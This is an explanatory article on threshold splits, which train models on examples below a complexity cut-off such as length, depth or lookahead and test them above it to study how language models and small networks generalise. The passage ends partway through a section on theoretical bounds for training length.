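# Splitting training and test data at a complexity threshold to test how language models generalise

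## What a threshold split is and what it tests

A threshold split divides data to test whether a machine-learning model can handle examples more complex than any it was trained on. The experimenter chooses a numerical measure of complexity, such as an example's length or how deeply its parts nest, and a cut-off value. The model trains on examples up to the cut-off and is tested on examples beyond it. Researchers apply such splits to language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting what comes next, and to small networks trained on artificial tasks.

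Bracket strings are a simple first example. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) divided one set of balanced strings twice, once by length and once by depth. In a balanced string, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order, as in ([]). Length is the number of tokens, the units in which a language model reads its input. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words, but in this study each bracket is a token. Depth is the largest number of brackets open at once.

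| Split | Training side | Left out | Test side |
|---|---|---|---|
| By length | at most 64 tokens (759 strings) | 65 to 127 tokens (117) | at least 128 tokens (124) |
| By depth | at most 4 (567 strings) | 5 to 7 (145) | at least 8 (288) |

The study's main subject is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. At each position in a sequence, a transformer computes weights over other positions and combines their information in proportion to those weights. This transformer was trained on a separate set of 10,000 strings, 22 to 512 tokens long and nested up to ten deep, so both the long and the deep test strings fell within the range of its training data. Only the probes were trained on one side of the split, for example on the short strings. A probe is a small separate model that estimates a quantity, such as the current depth, from the network's internal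 activations.

The set sizes support this. Both splits fit within the set of 1,000 strings used for the probes, but they cannot have come from the set of 10,000. If all but 883 of those 10,000 strings had been between 65 and 127 tokens long, the average length could not have exceeded 127 tokens, and it was 146.5.

The correlation between the depth probe's output and the true depth was 0.67 on strings like those the probe was fitted to, but fell to 0.18 on the long strings and 0.38 on the deep ones. This drop shows how the probe performs outside its training range. The transformer's own accuracy on brackets with distant partners stayed at 99.4% or more throughout, but this is not length generalisation, which means correct performance on sequences longer than any seen in training. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) does test length generalisation. Its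 networks trained on brackets of limited depth and then reached near-perfect accuracy on longer inputs.

### The definition

Let P be the distribution that generates the examples, c(x) the complexity dimension (a number computed for every example x) and τ the threshold. A threshold split then uses

- for training: P(x | c(x) ≤ τ)
- for testing: P(x | c(x) > τ)

Training examples are drawn from the original distribution restricted to c(x) ≤ τ, and test examples from the same distribution restricted to c(x) > τ. The training range is the set of values of c that occur in training, and the test range is the set of values above τ used in testing. Many designs also have a buffer, a band of values just above τ that appears in neither the training nor the test data. In the bracket study, τ is a length of 64 tokens, the buffer runs from 65 to 127, and the test condition becomes c(x) ≥ 128.

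*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, describes a more general scheme that includes threshold splits. The scheme starts from a base distribution, attaches a property to each example, and uses a yes-or-no rule on that property to assign examples to training or test. In a threshold split, the property is a number and the rule compares it with a cut-off. (In the review's notation, τ is the property, not the cut-off.) The review also classifies splits by how much the experimenter controls. An experimenter who cuts an existing corpus by sentence length controls only the rule, while one who generates the data, as in the bracket study, also controls the base distribution.

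Machine learning experimenters ordinarily shuffle the data and set part of it aside at random, so that training and test examples follow the same distribution. This is called in-distribution testing, and a test on any other distribution is called out-of-distribution. A threshold split is an out-of-distribution test with what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking an input to its right answer stays the same. For example, a bracket string of 200 tokens is balanced or unbalanced by the same criterion as one of 20.

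Covariate shift covers two different situations. In the first, a translation model might train on a corpus with few long sentences and then be tested mostly on long ones. A larger training sample would contain more long sentences. In the second, a threshold split, the probability of drawing a training example above τ is zero, so a training set of any size contains none. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls the first situation a reweighted shift and the second an out-of-support shift. The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce.

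Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that when test inputs lie outside the training support, the training distribution does not determine the right answers for them. Any answers to those inputs would be consistent with the training distribution, so no sample from it can reveal how far the true rule departs from a candidate rule there. Because the training distribution alone cannot give a usable bound on test error, they match test inputs with nearby training inputs and assume a limit on how fast the model's output can change from one input to another.

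### Why a random split cannot identify the rule

The same point has a simple form for threshold splits. Call the intended rule f, and let g be any other rule that agrees with f on every example with c(x) ≤ τ. A model that computes g makes no errors in training. It also makes none on a random test set from the training range, because g and f give identical answers there. The above-threshold test is the first place where the two can come apart. Its error for a model computing g is

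P(g(x) ≠ f(x) | c(x) > τ),

which can be anything from 0 to 1. A rule like g, right in the training range and wrong elsewhere, is known as a shortcut. Collecting more examples below the threshold may eliminate rules that fail somewhere in that range, but it can never eliminate g.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings as acceptable or not, using training data that two rules fitted equally well. One rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The training data contained no strings such as ))((, which satisfy the first rule but break the second. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on unseen strings of the same kind as the training data.

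The models fell into three groups when tested on the withheld strings. Some had learned to count, some had learned to check nesting, and a smaller third group judged these strings by their first symbol alone, though they did not do this on ordinary strings. The training data fit both the counting rule and the nesting rule. Models with a single layer never learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either, depending on the training settings and their random initial weights.

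This experiment withheld strings by their structure rather than by a numerical threshold. If Li and colleagues had instead tested on longer strings made by the same recipe, the counting models and the nesting models could both have scored perfectly, because the two rules agree on all such strings, whatever their length. A threshold on c can detect only shortcuts that stop working as c grows.

### From counting networks to language models

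The method predates the transformer. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers used it to study which formal languages a recurrent network could learn. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, and a recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time while updating an internal state. Researchers often used the language aⁿbⁿ, which contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so recognising it requires counting. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) describes how experimenters trained networks on values of n from 1 up to a threshold N, then tested them on larger values.

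*Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) lists a 2001 experiment by Gers and Schmidhuber in which an LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, trained on values of n up to 30 and was still correct at 1,000. But in 2018 Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs on n up to 100 and found that they accepted wrong strings at 256. In a series of studies on balanced brackets, the first trained LSTMs on strings up to length 50, tested them up to length 100, and concluded that the networks had learned the language. A follow-up tested longer strings and found errors at lengths under 1,000. The first study's measurements were sound, but its test range was too short to support its conclusion.

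Lake and Baroni (2018) extended the method from strings to meanings in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands such as "jump around left twice", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. Their best recurrent network got 99.8% of commands right on a random split, but at most 20.8% when the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) included this kind of test in a theory of compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new expressions by combining the meanings of their parts. They called it a test of productivity, after the idea that a speaker with finite means can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. They trained models on shorter sequences and tested them on longer ones.

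Productivity is closely related to systematicity, which concerns new combinations of known parts. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat", a phrase of the same length. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, treat productivity and length generalisation as the same thing. They add that most datasets for testing systematicity or productivity are synthetic, which leaves some doubt about how well they capture the variety of real problems.

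Language models brought new ways of training and new quantities to put a threshold on. Many experiments now take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) tried both methods on turning problems described in words into mathematical optimisation problems. The training problems had at most 11 variables. With both methods, accuracy was close to perfect on problems with up to 11 variables and collapsed almost entirely on problems with 12 to 20.

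The decline can be more gradual. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning at one reasoning depth kept some of their accuracy at greater depths, and those trained at larger depths kept it over a wider range of depths. The performance of the two models trained at the largest depths, 12 and 14, approached random guessing at roughly three times their training depth.

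Some recent studies measure complexity by the number of steps in the solution instead of by the problem itself. Language models often write out these intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets one threshold on the length of the executed steps and another on the depth of recursion, and includes a below-threshold test on unseen examples from the training range. Models using an ordinary chain of thought were nearly perfect on that test but degraded sharply on longer sequences of steps, so a failure to learn the task cannot explain the drop.

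### Two questions a split may serve

People run these experiments for two main reasons. One is to learn whether a model has acquired a general rule or something that matches the rule only in the training range. The other is to learn whether the model will handle harder cases when people use it. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues call the first motivation intrinsic and the second practical, and warn that the motivation affects both an experiment's design and the conclusions one can draw from it.

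The 2001 counting network is correct up to n = 1,000, which is good enough for a user whose strings never go beyond n = 500, however the network works. But this result is incomplete evidence that the network has learned the rule. The language aⁿbⁿ has no longest string, so a network that counts to 1,000 and then goes wrong has learned only an approximation to it. Lan and colleagues complain that studies often do not explain why a network stops generalising at some arbitrary point.

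*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a language model trained on Rubik's Cube puzzles at easier settings, such as three rotations, also solved puzzles at four and five. This result mostly bears on the practical question of whether a model can handle puzzles slightly harder than those available for training. It is weak evidence that the model learned a general method for solving the cube, because the test stops two rotations above the threshold.

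The two questions also call for different designs. To find out about a rule, the experimenter wants the two sides of the split to differ only in complexity, since any other difference could explain a failure. A test of readiness for use should often keep those other differences. Long legal documents, for instance, may also contain rarer words and more cross-references than short ones, and a test set without these features would no longer resemble the work the model has to do. An experimenter interested in the rule withholds hard examples from training even when they are plentiful, because the experiment depends on it. A developer building a product will usually do better to train on hard examples if they are available.

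## Choosing the complexity dimension and checking that it measures difficulty

Every threshold split orders its examples by a number c(x). This number is usually easy to compute, but it can be a poor measure of how difficult an example is for a model. A long problem may have a short solution, and the last sentence of a story about many objects may state the answer. If the examples above τ are no harder than those below it, a good score on them is weak evidence that the model can handle harder problems.

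Experimenters have mainly used these dimensions:

| Dimension | How to compute it | What it mainly demands of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | Tokens in the problem | Finding and combining information that lies far apart |
| Output length | Tokens in the correct answer | Keeping its place and stopping at the right point |
| Reasoning-trace length | Steps in the written-out solution | Repeating a procedure without a slip |
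| Recursion depth | Largest number of unfinished units open at once | Remembering what is still open |
| Proof depth | Inference steps from the given facts to the conclusion | Building on its own intermediate conclusions |
| Objects or slots | Number of separate items in the problem | Keeping track of which property belongs to which item |
| Branching factor | Options at a node, such as possible next steps | Choosing among alternatives |
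| Lookahead | Search steps needed to identify the right next node | Searching before committing to a choice |
| Name length | Tokens in a name | Copying names exactly and telling them apart |

### Length of the problem, the answer and the work

The first three dimensions need not rise together. Suppose a model has to decide whether a goal node can be reached from a start node in a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The shortest path may be only 2 edges long, but a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, might visit sixty other nodes before finding the goal. The search trace would then have more than 60 entries.

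In *Less is More*, Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) varied these lengths separately. They trained a small language model in four ways to write out such searches, then tested it on problems with long answers, long search traces or long shortest paths. Only the long traces made a significant difference. With three of the training methods, accuracy on depth-first search fell from 97.8% to 83.0%, from 95.8% to 87.0% and from 97.8% to 77.8%. With the fourth, it stayed above 99%. These drops may not be due to trace length itself. Searches that failed to find the goal tended to be short in the training data, so the test included many long failed searches, which the model had rarely seen in training.

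Experimenters can also separate input length from output length when they build the data. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) uses mazes without loops, in which the model has to write out the path between two nodes. Lengthening the path in a maze with a fixed number of nodes makes only the output longer, while adding nodes without changing the path length makes only the input longer.

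*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) similarly distinguishes the length of the text from the number of reasoning steps. It also proposes a formula for models trained at a single length, in which the error grows with the distance from that length in either direction. By this formula, a model trained only on long examples would do badly on short ones, even though the short ones are no more complex. Errors outside the training range therefore reflect both difficulty and unfamiliarity, so measuring difficulty requires a model that is familiar with the whole range.

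For computer programs, the counterpart of a reasoning trace is the execution trace, the sequence of steps a program carries out when it runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) asks models to predict a program's output for two inputs, one that produces a shorter trace and one that produces a longer trace. Across 2,397 such pairs, models got only the shorter case right 528 times and only the longer case right 147 times, so accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower on the longer traces. Using the same source code for both inputs rules out many alternative explanations for the drop. However, longer runs also tend to take different branches and produce different values, so the study does not attribute the drop to trace length alone.

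### Depth and the number of parts

The depth of a solution is the number of steps that must happen one after another, which can be smaller than the total number of steps. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding the four results in pairs, and so on, takes only three rounds. The additions within a round do not depend on one another, so the depth is 3. The difference matters for transformers, which process many positions in parallel. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) found that depth predicted difficulty better than the number of operations did. The trained transformer did best on examples with little depth, even when they were long.

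A test may also fail to show whether greater depth makes problems harder if the right answer is always the same. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen language models chains of rules of the form "if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2", together with the fact X0, and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. Most models scored close to 100% on chains of one rule up to 128. But the right answer in this part of the benchmark was always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would have scored 100%. The scores therefore don't show whether the models followed the rules or ignored them.

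Counting the parts of a problem has similar pitfalls. In *Compositional Generalization in Spoken Language Understanding*, Ray, Shen and Jin (2023) set a threshold on the number of slots, the pieces of information a system must pick out of a spoken request. "Show flights from Atlanta to Boston" has two slots, the departure city and the destination. They counted slots rather than words because a wordy request doesn't necessarily contain more information. They trained their models on requests with at most two slots from two existing datasets, ATIS (air travel) and SNIPS (entertainment, weather and restaurants).

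Overall, the standard model scored about 7 points lower on ATIS and 5 points lower on SNIPS than the same model trained on all the original training data. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed slots and false ones. Broken down by the number of slots, though, they show no steady decline:

| Slots in the request | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
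| ATIS | 76.0 | 89.4 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 92.9 |
| SNIPS | 100.0 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.5 | none |

On ATIS the lowest score is at two slots, inside the training range. The SNIPS scores drop just above the threshold and then barely change. Some of the irregularity may be chance, since the ATIS test set has only 163 requests. The overall loss could also have other causes, because the test requests used combinations of slots that never occurred in training, and the ATIS training set had shrunk from 4,978 requests to 1,494. The restricted training data made the model worse, but the experiment gives little reason to think that six slots are harder than three.

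### Branching and lookahead

In a search problem, the branching factor is the number of options at a node. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), language models try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links. Offering more links at each step (30, 50 or 70) made the task harder on routes of the same length.

A larger branching factor also makes guessing less successful. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies a star-shaped graph in which D arms of equal length lead away from the start node. Given the node at the end of one arm, the model has to write out that arm. The only real choice is the first node, so a guess is right with probability 1/D. The accuracy of a model that always guessed would fall from 50% at D = 2 to 20% at D = 5, so accuracies at different branching factors are comparable only after correcting for guessing.

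Distance to the goal can be a misleading measure of how much searching a problem needs. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use lookahead, a measure from earlier work on training transformers to search. Lookahead is the number of steps a breadth-first search takes to establish which neighbour of the start node leads to the goal. The search moves outward from the start one layer of nodes at a time. They also record the number of branches, meaning edges that leave the start node.

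Their small example has a start node 5, a goal node 6 and these edges:

```
5 → 3 → 6
5 → 4 → 1
```

The first search step reaches nodes 3 and 4, either of which could lead to the goal. The second step reaches node 6 through node 3, which shows that node 3 is on the path to the goal. The lookahead and the number of branches are both 2.

In a chain of a thousand nodes with the start at one end and the goal at the other, the start node has a single neighbour, so the first search step identifies the right next node and the lookahead is 1. If the start node has a second neighbour that is a dead end, the second search step eliminates it, and the lookahead is only 2 however far away the goal is. A lookahead of 50 requires a goal at least 50 steps away and at least one wrong branch that continues for about 50 steps.

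Large graphs can therefore be easy to search. Rameshkumar and colleagues examined the hard portion of NLGraph, an existing benchmark whose graphs are random, with an edge between any two nodes with probability p. For N nodes, the average path length in such a graph is approximately

(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 1/2.

The hard portion has at least 26 nodes per graph and p of at least 0.3, which gives an average path length of at most about 1.8. Lookahead cannot exceed the path length, so its average is also at most about 1.8. Two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, found a correct path in 96% and 99% of these cases, but their accuracy dropped abruptly on new graphs with much larger lookaheads. The benchmark had measured difficulty by the number of nodes, but adding nodes had hardly increased the amount of search.

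A lookahead of 1 means only that the next step is easy to choose. A model that must write out an entire chain can still lose its place, and Rameshkumar and colleagues found more failures on longer chains. Other features besides lookahead can also make a path hard to find. In *Spectral Journey* (2025), small transformers learned to write out shortest paths, and longer paths were not necessarily harder. The models failed mostly on graphs with many near-optimal alternatives, such as several paths of length 5 beside a shortest path of length 4.

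### Name length

A problem can also become harder while its logic stays the same. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on logic problems made of facts and if-then rules. The model had to derive new facts one at a time until it could determine whether a given statement was true. In one preliminary experiment, the statements had made-up names, such as "qwert" or "zxcv", in which every letter was a separate token.

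The training problems used names of up to n tokens, with n set to 2, 3, 4 or 5 in different runs. For each length, the experimenters generated up to 1,000 names and kept half of them out of training. They tested the model below the threshold on held-out names of up to n tokens, and above it on names of n + 1 tokens. Every letter had occurred in training, so unfamiliar tokens could not explain a failure.

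The models did well on unseen names of up to n tokens and worse on names one token longer. Those trained with n = 2 or 3 tended to cut the longer names off after n tokens, and those with larger n sometimes did the same. This is damaging in a logic problem because a shortened name may refer to a different statement or to none. For n of 4 or more, accuracy on the longer names was lower still when the name in the question began with the same letters as another name in the problem, as "abcde" and "abcdf" do. On names of five or six tokens, models occasionally repeated the same names in a loop.

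Longer names also make the whole problem longer, but total length is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure. The training problems already varied widely in size, from 5 to 20 statements and up to 40 rules, and an error that stops at exactly n tokens suggests that the names are the cause. The models failed at copying, which is not evidence that they could not apply the rules. Someone who used total input length as the complexity dimension, and let name length vary with it, could easily mistake a copying failure for a failure to apply the rules.

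### Stated and required complexity

Programs that generate logic problems usually start by generating a proof. If the proof has five steps, for example, they present its starting facts as the problem and record the depth as 5. This stated complexity describes only that proof. The required complexity, which is the minimum needed for any solution, can be lower because a solver may be able to use a shorter or different proof.

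Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, measured this difference in existing datasets. They define a step as applying one rule to particular premises to reach a particular conclusion. A step is mandatory if every proof of the goal uses it, which one can test by forbidding the step and checking whether the goal is still provable.

Their main example is a chain with six premises:

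a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e, e → f

The goal is f. The planted proof reaches it in five steps, deriving b, c, d, e and f in turn by modus ponens, the rule that derives B from A and A → B. If modus ponens is the only rule, every proof of f needs all five steps.

If the solver also has a second rule, hypothetical syllogism, it can derive A → C from A → B and B → C, and so join two implications before using either of them. Every proof then merges neighbours in the row of six premises until only f is left. This always takes five merges, but they can be grouped in different ways. There are 2 ways with two implications, 5 with three, 14 with four and 42 with five. These 42 are the minimal proofs that Juran and colleagues count, meaning proofs from which no step can be dropped.

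None of the original five steps occurs in all 42 proofs. For example, the step from a and a → b to b is unnecessary if the solver first combines a → b and b → c into a → c. The number of mandatory steps therefore falls from five to zero, although the problem still needs five steps and all six premises. Because a problem with no mandatory steps is not necessarily easy, the count is most useful alongside the size of the smallest proof.

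As this example shows, the number of mandatory steps depends on the inference rules allowed. Adding a rule can make a mandatory step avoidable by opening a way around it, but it cannot close a way around that already exists. A step that an audit finds avoidable therefore stays avoidable under any larger set of rules, whereas a finding that a step is mandatory holds only for the rules in the audit. When Juran and colleagues added rules that do two steps at once, the average number of mandatory steps on one set of problems fell from 11.1 to 8.7, but the problems kept much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is an identical order). This is reassuring, because a threshold split depends mostly on the order.

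The audit found large differences between datasets with the same stated depth. ProofWriter and FLD×2 are widely used collections of generated reasoning problems. The last row of the table shows problems that Juran and colleagues built themselves, checking that every planted step was mandatory. All figures are averages per problem.

| Problems | Stated | Steps in the smallest proof | Mandatory steps |
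|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 |
| Built to have only mandatory steps | 13.31 | 13.31 | 13.31 |

ProofWriter problems require almost all of their stated depth. By contrast, a depth-5 problem in FLD×2 has only about two steps that every solver must take, and its smallest proof has about three. Part of this gap arises because FLD×2 counts steps that apply a general statement to an individual, and the audit does not. Without those steps, the stated depth would average 4.35. The averages also leave out the 35% of depth-5 problems that the audit's rules could not derive, such as those that argue from a temporary assumption, so the required depth of the whole set could be somewhat higher.

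If an experimenter set τ at a stated depth of 3 in FLD×2 and tested on depth 5, many of the test problems would have proofs of three steps or fewer. A model could solve these without generalising to proofs longer than those in training. The same split on ProofWriter would mostly test generalisation to longer proofs.

ProverQA, another reasoning dataset, has the same flaw as FLD×2. It supplies a chain of reasoning with each problem and sorts the problems into three levels of difficulty. Juran and colleagues found that a smaller set of premises was enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones, so the stated chains are least reliable for the hard problems, which an experimenter would use for testing. They also examined stories about objects that people put into, take out of and move between boxes. An earlier analysis had counted the operations that changed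 the box being asked about. When there were five or more, the answer depended on fewer operations than the analysis had counted in 94% of cases, because later operations overwrote earlier ones. In the basic version of the task, the last sentence to mention an object always gave its location, however long the story was.

Required depth predicts errors for at least some models. On the purpose-built problems, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, was 89% with one to three mandatory steps, 40% with four to seven, and 10% with thirteen or more. Its accuracy still fell with depth when the number of premises was held roughly constant. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-31B fell only from 100% to 95% over the same range, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors at any depth.

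A rise in errors along a dimension is not enough to show that the dimension causes them. In FLD×2, errors increase with stated depth, but longer proofs also more often involve general statements, and the dataset words many of these with "some" or "something" where the meaning is "every". At the same stated depth, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy was 20 to 40 points lower on problems with a general statement than on those without one. Changing only the misleading word raised its accuracy on the affected problems from 59% to 66%, though the uncertainty interval for the gain extended down to zero.

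Outside logic, the length of the shortest valid solution is often the simplest measure of required complexity. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) groups tasks for tool-using language models by this length and finds that accuracy generally falls as it increases. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* found that models completed fewer routes as the shortest route got longer, and checked this relationship when defining its difficulty levels. The shortest routes are 3 or 4 pages in the easy level, 5 or 6 in the medium level and 7 or 8 in the hard level.

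### When longer cases are easier

Difficulty can even fall as the chosen measure of complexity rises. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on an artificial collection of facts governed by rules. In a typical rule, a path of two relations implies a third: if x has relation r1 to y, and y has relation r2 to z, then x has relation r3 to z. The rules differed in path length. Test cases with paths of one or two relations were consistently harder than those with three or more.

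The short rules were harder because they were so broad that several answers could fit the same question, while the longer rules left fewer possibilities. With a threshold at two steps, an experimenter would have trained on the harder cases and tested on the easier ones. High accuracy above the threshold would then have looked like generalisation to harder problems, even though the problems were easier.

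Jin and colleagues note that difficulty has no single rigorous definition for language models. In the main part of their study, they therefore use four measures: reasoning complexity, the number of answer options, context length, and conflict between the context and what the model has learned.

### Depth in tasks for agents

Agents are language models that act on a computer, read the result and decide what to do next. Developers often describe an agent task by the number of turns a model takes to complete it. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue that this number reflects the model's habits as well as the task. They studied tasks in a terminal, where the agent types commands and reads the text that comes back, and distinguished work from depth. Work is the number of operations a task needs. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in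 sequence because the agent has to read the output of one turn before it can choose what to do in the next. Renaming a thousand files by a known pattern is a lot of work, but a single script can do it in one turn. Repairing a server may take few commands but still require several turns if a second fault becomes visible only after the first is fixed.

They estimated work by the number of lines in a reference solution. To estimate depth, they told the agent that it had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, stopped it at that limit, and recorded the smallest limit under which either of two models succeeded. Of the computer-generated tasks they counted as solved, 94% needed no more than three turns. One dataset's creators had reported an average of 16.3 turns, but its median depth was 1. At that depth, the agent can issue all its commands before reading any output.

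The 94% covers only 296 of the 610 generated tasks in the sample. The method gives no estimate for tasks that neither model solves, which may well be the deeper ones. The estimate also depends on how well the models combine commands. Adding the second model lowered the estimate for a quarter of the existing tasks on which that model ran.

Even so, the estimate is useful. Among 105 solved tasks that people had written or reviewed, other models succeeded less often on deeper tasks after adjustment for the amount of work (rank correlation −0.31). After adjustment for depth, the number of turns a model took had no detectable relation to success. The generated tasks' difficulty labels predicted success little better, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11. However, only tasks with both high depth and high work were clearly harder than the rest.

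### Testing a dimension before making the split

These cases suggest a procedure for choosing a dimension and checking it before dividing the data.

1. Decide which ability the experiment is about, and choose the dimension that puts demands on it. For searching, this would be lookahead, since a graph can gain nodes or distance without needing more search. For exact copying, it might be name length.

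2. Compute the value from each finished example instead of copying the generator's setting. Where possible, use a solver to find the shortest solution and the mandatory steps, and state which rules the solver may use. If the stated and required values differ, sort the examples by the required value or discard those that disagree.

3. Work out how well simple strategies would do at each value. These include guessing, always giving the same answer, and repeating the last item mentioned. This step would have exposed the chains whose answer was always "True" and the box stories that the last mention solves. It also reveals questions with more than one acceptable answer, if the solver lists all the answers.

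4. Run a pilot on examples from the whole range, with a similar number at each value. The best model for this is a full-range control, the same model trained on examples from both sides of the intended threshold, because the long examples are then not unfamiliar to it. Existing language models can serve as a cheaper substitute, and difficulty scores based on their answers are a further check, but nobody can be sure which values they met in training.

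5. Include models of different strengths. On the purpose-built logic problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone would have suggested that depth made no difference, while gpt-oss-120b showed a steep decline. If a model masters the whole range, the order in which it learns the examples during training may still show which are harder.

6. Vary the chosen dimension while holding the others fixed, as in the mazes with longer paths but the same number of nodes. Where this is impossible, compare matched pairs, such as two inputs to the same program, and record what else changes between them.

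7. Plot accuracy against the dimension, after allowing for guessing, and show the uncertainty at each value. If accuracy falls steadily, the dimension is a reasonable choice. If it rises, look for ambiguity or shortcuts among the low values before going further. If it stays flat even for weak models, the split may still be a fair test of length generalisation, since a model can fail on long inputs that would have been easy after training on them. It should not be presented as a test on harder problems.

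## Setting the threshold and filling the range below it

After choosing a complexity dimension, an experimenter must decide where to put the threshold τ, whether to leave a buffer above it, how far beyond it to test, and how to spread the training examples below it. Most of the theory concerns τ, because a threshold can be too low for any learner to work out the intended rule.

### Cutting a dataset or setting a generator

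With an existing dataset, the experimenter can sort the examples by c(x) and cut at a quantile. A cut at the 75th percentile, for instance, puts the simplest three quarters in training. This leaves a reasonable number of examples on each side, but τ depends on the dataset. The 75th percentile might be 20 words in one corpus and 60 in another.

A quantile split also leaves less data to use, since training excludes every example above τ and neither set includes the buffer. In the bracket study, the length threshold of 64 falls at about the 76th percentile of the 1,000 strings, and the buffer removes 117 of the strings above it, leaving 124 for testing. With that many test strings, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Lowering τ enlarges the test set but shrinks the training set. The limit of two slots, for example, removed 70% of the ATIS training requests.

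An experimenter who generates the data can choose τ directly and produce as many examples as needed on each side of it. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues trained transformers to judge whether a sequence of actions reaches a given goal. They trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of 101 to 200. In two of their three domains, longer plans also involved more objects, so they ran further tests that varied one while holding the other fixed. An existing corpus seldom has enough examples for such tests.

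A generator can run out of distinct examples below the threshold. There are only 60 different strings of two to five binary digits, so with τ = 5 a model could memorise all of them, leaving no unseen strings for a below-threshold test. If a generator rarely produces complex examples, the experimenter has to write a new one that aims at a chosen value of c. A low threshold can also remove a whole type of example from training, as a length threshold does to one template of SCAN commands.

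### When no learner could find the rule

If the rule is to accept balanced brackets nested at most four deep, the shortest balanced string that breaks it is ((((())))), which has ten symbols. Training strings of at most eight symbols fit a limit of four and a limit of five equally well, and adding more of them won't distinguish the two limits. If the rule is instead to accept strings containing at least 1,024 a's, the right answer for any string shorter than that is "no", so a model that always answers "no" makes no errors on those strings.

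Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, describe a 2021 experiment on addition by Nogueira and colleagues. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit numbers. When trained on 30-digit numbers, however, models did generalise to 60 digits. An experimenter who tried only the 15-digit threshold might have concluded that these models could not generalise on addition.

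A threshold can be high enough to rule out every wrong rule only if the candidate rules are limited, for example to those that a transformer of a given size can compute. Without a limit, for any τ some rule agrees with the intended one up to τ and differs from it above. If there are finitely many candidates, each pair of different rules has a shortest string on which they disagree. The length of the longest such string is a sufficient training length, because a learner that has seen the right answer for every string up to that length can eliminate every wrong candidate. Yang and colleagues call this length the length complexity of the set of rules.

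### How long the training strings must be

A transformer can sometimes process a long string much as it processes a short one. For example, a network whose output depends only on the proportion of a's in its input gives the same output for 10,000 tokens with 3,000 a's as for ten tokens with three. If two such networks agree on all strings of ten tokens, they must also agree on the long string.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) turn this idea into a proof in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. Given a network f that computes the intended rule, a trained network g, and a long string x, they construct a string z of at most N tokens that simulates x, meaning that each network gives nearly the same output on z as on x. If f and g agree on all strings up to length N, they agree on z, and therefore nearly agree on x.

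The proof concerns limit transformers, idealised networks with no maximum input length. Xinting Huang and colleagues (2025) had introduced them and proved that, for any task such a network can express, some finite training length is enough, but not how long it is. For networks with one layer, Izzo and colleagues show that it is at most a constant times

max(2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷S⁶w²/ε²).

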